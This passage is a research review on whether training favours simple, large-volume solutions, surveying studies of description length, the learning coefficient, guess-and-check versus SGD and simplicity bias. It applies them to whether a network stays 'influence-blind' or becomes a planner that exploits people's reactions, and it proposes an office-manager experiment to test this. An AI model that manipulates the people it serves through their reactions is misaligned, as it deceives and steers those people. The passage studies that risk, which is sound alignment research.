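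### Measures that rise and fall together

Compressibility is a practical stand-in for description length. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* compares it with the local learning coefficient λ in Pythia language models of up to 6.9 billion weights. The researchers rounded every weight to one of a set of evenly spaced values and looked for the fewest values that kept the rise in loss within 0.5. Checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) with a higher λ needed more values. Over much of training the relation was nearly linear, and λ accounted for about 98% of the variation among the checkpoints in the fit.

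The paper also proves a theorem that connects λ with description length. Suppose a sender transmits n records by first describing a model and then using it to encode the records. In a suitable code, this takes about λ · ln n nats more than encoding with the true distribution would. With λ = 100 and a million records, the extra length is about 1,380 nats, or 2,000 bits. Models with a large volume have short descriptions in this code, as they do whenever volume is used to define description length.

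The more closely the measures agree, the harder it is to find out which one matters. The Pythia experiment also compares checkpoints that differ in accuracy, since both λ and the number of values rose as the models learned, so it doesn't show which of two equally accurate solutions training would select.

*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves a result that connects volume with network size. It considers networks drawn at random from all the weight settings that fit the training data. These networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Suppose a small network, w units wide and d layers deep, could explain the data, but the drawn network is W units wide and D layers deep. After n examples, the drawn network's probability of an error on a new input is at most about w·d·W·D/n, ignoring logarithmic factors.

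The bound depends on w and d because a large network can contain the small one in many ways. The units that form the small network must be nearly unaffected by the others, which restricts the weights leading into them, but most other weights can vary freely. If the small network uses 10 of the 1,000 units in each layer, the restriction applies to about 1% of the weights. Depth also matters because small changes to the weights can build up from layer to layer, so a deep network may need more precise weights.

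The penalty in this bound is about 3.2 times as large for the 36 layers of a same-goal full planner that looks three exchanges ahead as for the direct imitator's 10 layers, if both are equally wide. If the planner also runs 50 copies of the human model side by side, the ratio rises to about 160. But the bound gives only a minimum volume for each procedure, so it can't show that the planner's volume is smaller than the imitator's. It also applies only to new inputs of the same kind as the training inputs, so it doesn't cover what a network does once people start to react to it.

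If an adversary changes m of the labels, the bound rises to W(wD + m)d/n for every candidate. Madhow and Wang prove this by attaching a memory for the wrong labels to the small network, much as Hebbar added a list of corrections to each description length. With a fixed share of wrong labels, the guaranteed error is about W times that share, so for a network 1,000 units wide, the guarantee is useful only if fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong.

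### Simple solutions first

If a simple solution is less accurate than a complex one, a model may learn the simple one first and then replace it. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) explains this by adding the length of a hypothesis's description to the length of the data's description given that hypothesis. The theory predicts that a model moves from a simple shortcut to a more complex feature only when this shortens the description of the data by more than it lengthens the description of the hypothesis.

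In the invented count of description lengths, the direct imitator was 20 bits shorter than the same-goal full planner. If taking reactions into account saves 0.1 bits on every record in which a person reacts, the planner becomes the better hypothesis after 200 such records. That takes two million records if one in 10,000 includes a reaction, and it never happens if none do. Marty and colleagues add that more data can make an unreliable complex cue worth learning, and that limiting the data can prevent this. By the same reasoning, developers might keep a network influence-blind by limiting the number of reactions in its training data.

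The result closest to a choice between decision procedures comes from reinforcement learning. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) predict that training will move from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret, where regret is the reward lost compared with the best policy. When they trained agents in a gridworld, a small artificial world of squares, regret fell in sudden steps as λ rose.

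In this experiment, simplicity affected which policy training reached first, but training then moved on to more complex policies that earned more. An influence-blind policy could be such an early step only if it had a lower λ than a policy that exploits people's reactions, and we can't tell from the gridworld result whether it does.

In language models, the mix of training examples can change how long a simple solution lasts. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) points out that a model can often predict a text from several features, such as particular phrases, style or topic. The loss falls as soon as the model learns the easiest one, even if it hasn't learned the others. To counter this, the paper proposes training a smaller model for about a third of a pass through the data, using its losses to separate easy examples from difficult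 ones, and then repeating or rephrasing the difficult ones. Repeating examples in which people react would similarly increase the benefit of counting influence.

*The Density of Thought* (2026) describes synthetic experiments that trained language models with 2 to 50 million weights on sentences of seven levels of complexity. Even when all levels were equally common, the models gave too much probability to complex sentences. They also learned a distribution that favoured complex sentences at least twice as accurately as one that favoured simple sentences. These results do not necessarily contradict a general preference for simplicity, because they measure the complexity of text, and a simple procedure can produce complicated text. The direct imitator, for example, will write an elaborate plan if that is what the person would write.

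Another kind of measure depends only on the function a network has learned. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) approximates that function with polynomials and counts high-degree terms as complex. A straight line has degree one, while a curve with many bends needs a high degree. Penalising high-degree terms during training improved generalisation in image and text classification, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If ordinary training already found the lowest-degree function that fits, the penalty would have made little difference. Low degree may therefore predict good generalisation without predicting what ordinary training selects.

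### Does training follow volume?

According to the volume hypothesis, networks generalise well because solutions that generalise fill much more of parameter space than solutions that don't. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) attributes this to a bias towards simple functions. If simple functions have large volumes and the pattern in the data is simple, a random network that fits the data will probably have learned the pattern. The hypothesis predicts what training selects only if training finds solutions roughly in proportion to their volumes.

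Scherlis and Belrose compared two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights each. They trained one normally and "poisoned" the other by adding a term to its loss that encouraged mistakes on a separate set of images. Both networks fitted the training images, but the poisoned one did worse on new images and had a smaller volume. Their estimator detected the difference in volume even on ordinary training images, where the two networks behaved alike. The poisoned network had the larger volume early in training, until it began to overfit after about 30,000 steps.

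These networks resemble two decision procedures that agree on fixed records and differ elsewhere. Ordinary training produced the network with more volume, which fits the volume hypothesis. But the poisoned network had to learn mistakes on top of the correct pattern, so it probably also has a longer description and a larger circuit. The experiment therefore doesn't distinguish the effect of volume from that of description length or circuit size.

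An older and more direct test compares how likely training is to find a function with how likely random weights are to implement it. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues typically trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment and counted how often each function appeared. They identified a function by its answers on a test set, so with 100 test images, a function was a string of 100 yes-or-no answers. They then estimated how often a random network that fits the training data would give the same string.

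The two probabilities agreed closely across several network designs, several variants of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and tasks that included recognising digits and judging film reviews. Among functions that fitted the training data, the probability under random weights varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude and was highest for simple functions with few errors. Mingard and colleagues concluded that SGD is not the main source of the preference for simplicity.

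Their estimate of the random probabilities is exact only for infinitely wide networks, although they cite earlier evidence that it works well for finite ones. For one of their two loss functions, they calculated the random probability only for functions that training had already found, so a function with a large volume that training avoids would not have shown up in that comparison.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested the hypothesis without this approximation in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*. Their "guess-and-check" method draws random weights until a network classifies every training image correctly. They used LeNet, a small image-recognition network with over 10,000 weights, and trained it on 2 to 32 images from two classes. Such a network can fit the training images and still misclassify all 10,000 test images, but guess-and-check reached test accuracy similar to SGD's.

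This similarity holds only between networks with similar losses. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that SGD does much better when they compare all the networks together, because guess-and-check mostly finds solutions with higher losses. Guess-and-check also can't handle much data. On average, coin tosses match the labels of 16 images once in 65,536 attempts and those of 32 images once in about 4.3 billion. For larger training sets, Chiang and colleagues used other gradient-free searches, and they say those experiments don't directly support the volume hypothesis.

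### When gradient descent finds rarer solutions

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the starting weights had put SGD at a disadvantage in Chiang and colleagues' comparison with guess-and-check. Chiang and colleagues drew each starting weight uniformly from between −1 and 1, which makes the network's outputs large. Once such a network classifies every training image correctly, its loss is so small that training almost stops. Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with 2,000 networks that each learned to distinguish zeros from sevens using 16 images. With the original starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and guess-and-check 82.8%. With better-scaled starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess-and-check hardly changed.

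Scaling all the weights in a layer doesn't change which class a ReLU network chooses, so it doesn't change the volume of networks that make a given set of choices. Yet SGD's error rate fell from 16.4% to 3.7% after the scaling, and Peleg and Hein conclude that the functions SGD then found occupy only a small part of the volume that fits the training images. They trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so the improvement doesn't depend on that penalty.

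Peleg and Hein attribute the improvement to larger margins, meaning that the boundary between the two classes lies farther from the examples. If language models have a similar preference, it might favour influence-blindness for much the same reason that Belrose and Pope give in their argument about small changes in the input, but the preference would come from SGD rather than volume.

Making the networks wider improved SGD but had little effect on guess-and-check. Making them deeper worsened both in similar ways, which suggests that the effect of depth came from the architecture. Neither comparison shows that training selects for shallow procedures, since a deep network can learn a procedure that needs only a few of its layers.

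Mathematical work gives a different result for depth. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies matrix factorisation, in which a simplified network reconstructs a table of numbers from a few measurements. The table has low rank, meaning a few basic patterns combine to produce all its entries. The paper proves that, for certain activation functions, guess-and-check gets worse as the network gets wider, until it does no better than random weights that ignore the data. It also proves that, for linear networks with suitably scaled weights, guess-and-check improves with depth until it is perfect. In the paper's experiments, gradient descent generalised well throughout.

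The result for width is compatible with Madhow and Wang's theorem. Their bound grows in proportion to W, so if the network gets wider while the number of examples stays the same, the bound eventually guarantees nothing. The proofs also assume different kinds of network. Together, these studies suggest that volume can explain much of what small networks learn, but that gradient descent sometimes favours solutions that are rare among those that fit the data. A larger volume for influence-blind behaviour would therefore be evidence, but not conclusive evidence, that training favours it.

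### Changing the preference for simplicity

The starting weights can also change which functions have large volumes. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, used this to weaken the preference for simplicity. Their networks had ten layers of 40 units and learned yes-or-no functions of seven yes-or-no inputs. Each network trained on 64 of the 128 possible input combinations and then predicted the answers for the other 64. About 18 billion billion functions fit each training set perfectly.

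The networks used tanh units, which flatten large inputs. When the starting weights were small, simple functions had much more volume than complex ones, and training usually found functions at least as simple as the true one. When the starting weights were eight times as large, this preference was weaker. Training then typically found functions more complex than the true one, and the networks made many more mistakes when the true function was simple. Mingard and colleagues could predict the main differences by multiplying, for each level of complexity, the probability that random weights produce a function of that complexity by how well such functions fitted the data.

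This is better evidence for volume than a correlation alone, because the researchers changed the volumes and the learned functions changed in the predicted direction. But larger starting weights can also affect how SGD moves. In Peleg and Hein's ReLU networks, the scale of the weights changed what SGD found without changing the volumes. In tanh networks, the scale may affect both the volumes and how SGD moves.

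The experiment also shows that a strong preference for each simple function may not make simple functions more probable in total. Even with the larger starting weights, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But the number of functions with a description length of K bits grows as 2^K. If the probability of each function falls as 2^(−K), the total probability is the same at every length. If it falls only as 2^(−K/2), all the 60-bit functions together are about a million times as probable as all the 20-bit functions. Similarly, a simple influence-blind procedure could be more probable than any one full planner but less probable than all the full planners with different goals combined.

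The choice of optimiser has had smaller effects. In the 2020 experiments, Mingard and colleagues found slight but measurable differences between variants of SGD. Changing the batch size also changed the probabilities of different functions, and adjusting the learning rate could compensate for this. These results partly agree with those of Lau and colleagues, who found that batch size, learning rate and momentum all affect λ.

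Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the volume hypothesis could explain why adaptive methods such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each weight, often generalise worse than plain SGD. Adaptive methods behave somewhat as if they took steps of equal size in the network's outputs instead of its weights, which would partly cancel the advantage that simple functions get from filling more of parameter space. If so, influence-blindness could have a smaller advantage under Adam than under SGD, even with the same architecture and data.

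### From digits to decision procedures

Most of the tests that compare volume with the results of training use small logical functions or images, where many of the measures agree. For example, a function that always answers "yes" has a short description, runs quickly, needs almost no gates and probably has a large volume. The tests also have to use a substitute for description length, which for the logical functions is a compression score based on repeated stretches in the list of answers. By that score, the first 128 binary digits of pi would be complex, although a short program can print them. If a network failed to learn those digits, that would be evidence against description length as the deciding measure, but volume or running time could still explain the failure.

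Most of these experiments also test networks on the same kind of images or logical inputs they were trained on, whereas the four candidates differ only on inputs unlike the training records. The results carry over only if the preference that helps a network recognise new digits also governs its behaviour in situations that training never included.

The differences would also have to be large enough for the preference to matter. In the 2020 experiments, the random probabilities varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude, so a relation can look close even if individual functions are off by a factor of a thousand. If a working cut takes 37 bits, as in the invented count, and training follows volume exactly, the chance of seeing at least one such network in a million runs is about one in 137,000. Finding one would be strong evidence against that estimate of the gap or the assumption that training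 follows volume.

Pretraining makes the comparison harder, because later training starts from weights that already contain a model of people. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* cites Aghajanyan and colleagues (2021), who adapted RoBERTa, a language model with 335 million parameters, to a new task by moving its weights along only 200 directions, and reached 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning. The result supports Hebbar's assumption that fine-tuning adds little to the functions a network already has. But the number of directions is too coarse a measure to distinguish the candidates. At 16 bits per direction, 200 directions take 3,200 bits to specify, and the largest gap between the candidates in the invented count is 243 bits.

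Volume measured from random starting weights also doesn't capture whether pretraining has left the network with a reusable planner. The relevant quantity would be closer to the share of possible training paths, starting from the pretrained weights, that lead to each procedure. Scherlis and Belrose propose estimating something similar for ordinary training, the volume of starting weights that lead to a given final behaviour.

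Researchers could study the choice directly on a small scale by training 1,000 copies of a network, starting from different random weights, on fixed records of an office manager's replies. They could then let a simulated manager read the drafts. Networks that draft C use the chance to change the reply, and those that draft A do not. The pretraining would have to include enough about the manager for a network to predict that C works. The researchers could distinguish the measures by varying the number of layers, the number of candidate replies and whether pretraining teaches a reusable planner.

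Adding a reusable planner should increase the share of C if description length matters most, while adding layers should increase it if depth matters most and C brings a benefit only after several exchanges. A direct imitator and a link-cutting planner could both choose A, so the researchers would also have to examine a network's internal calculations to tell which it was. If none of the 1,000 networks drafted C, the researchers could say with 95% confidence that the probability of C was below about 0.3%. That would rule out an even split between the two kinds of behaviour, but it would be far too weak to confirm odds of billions to one.
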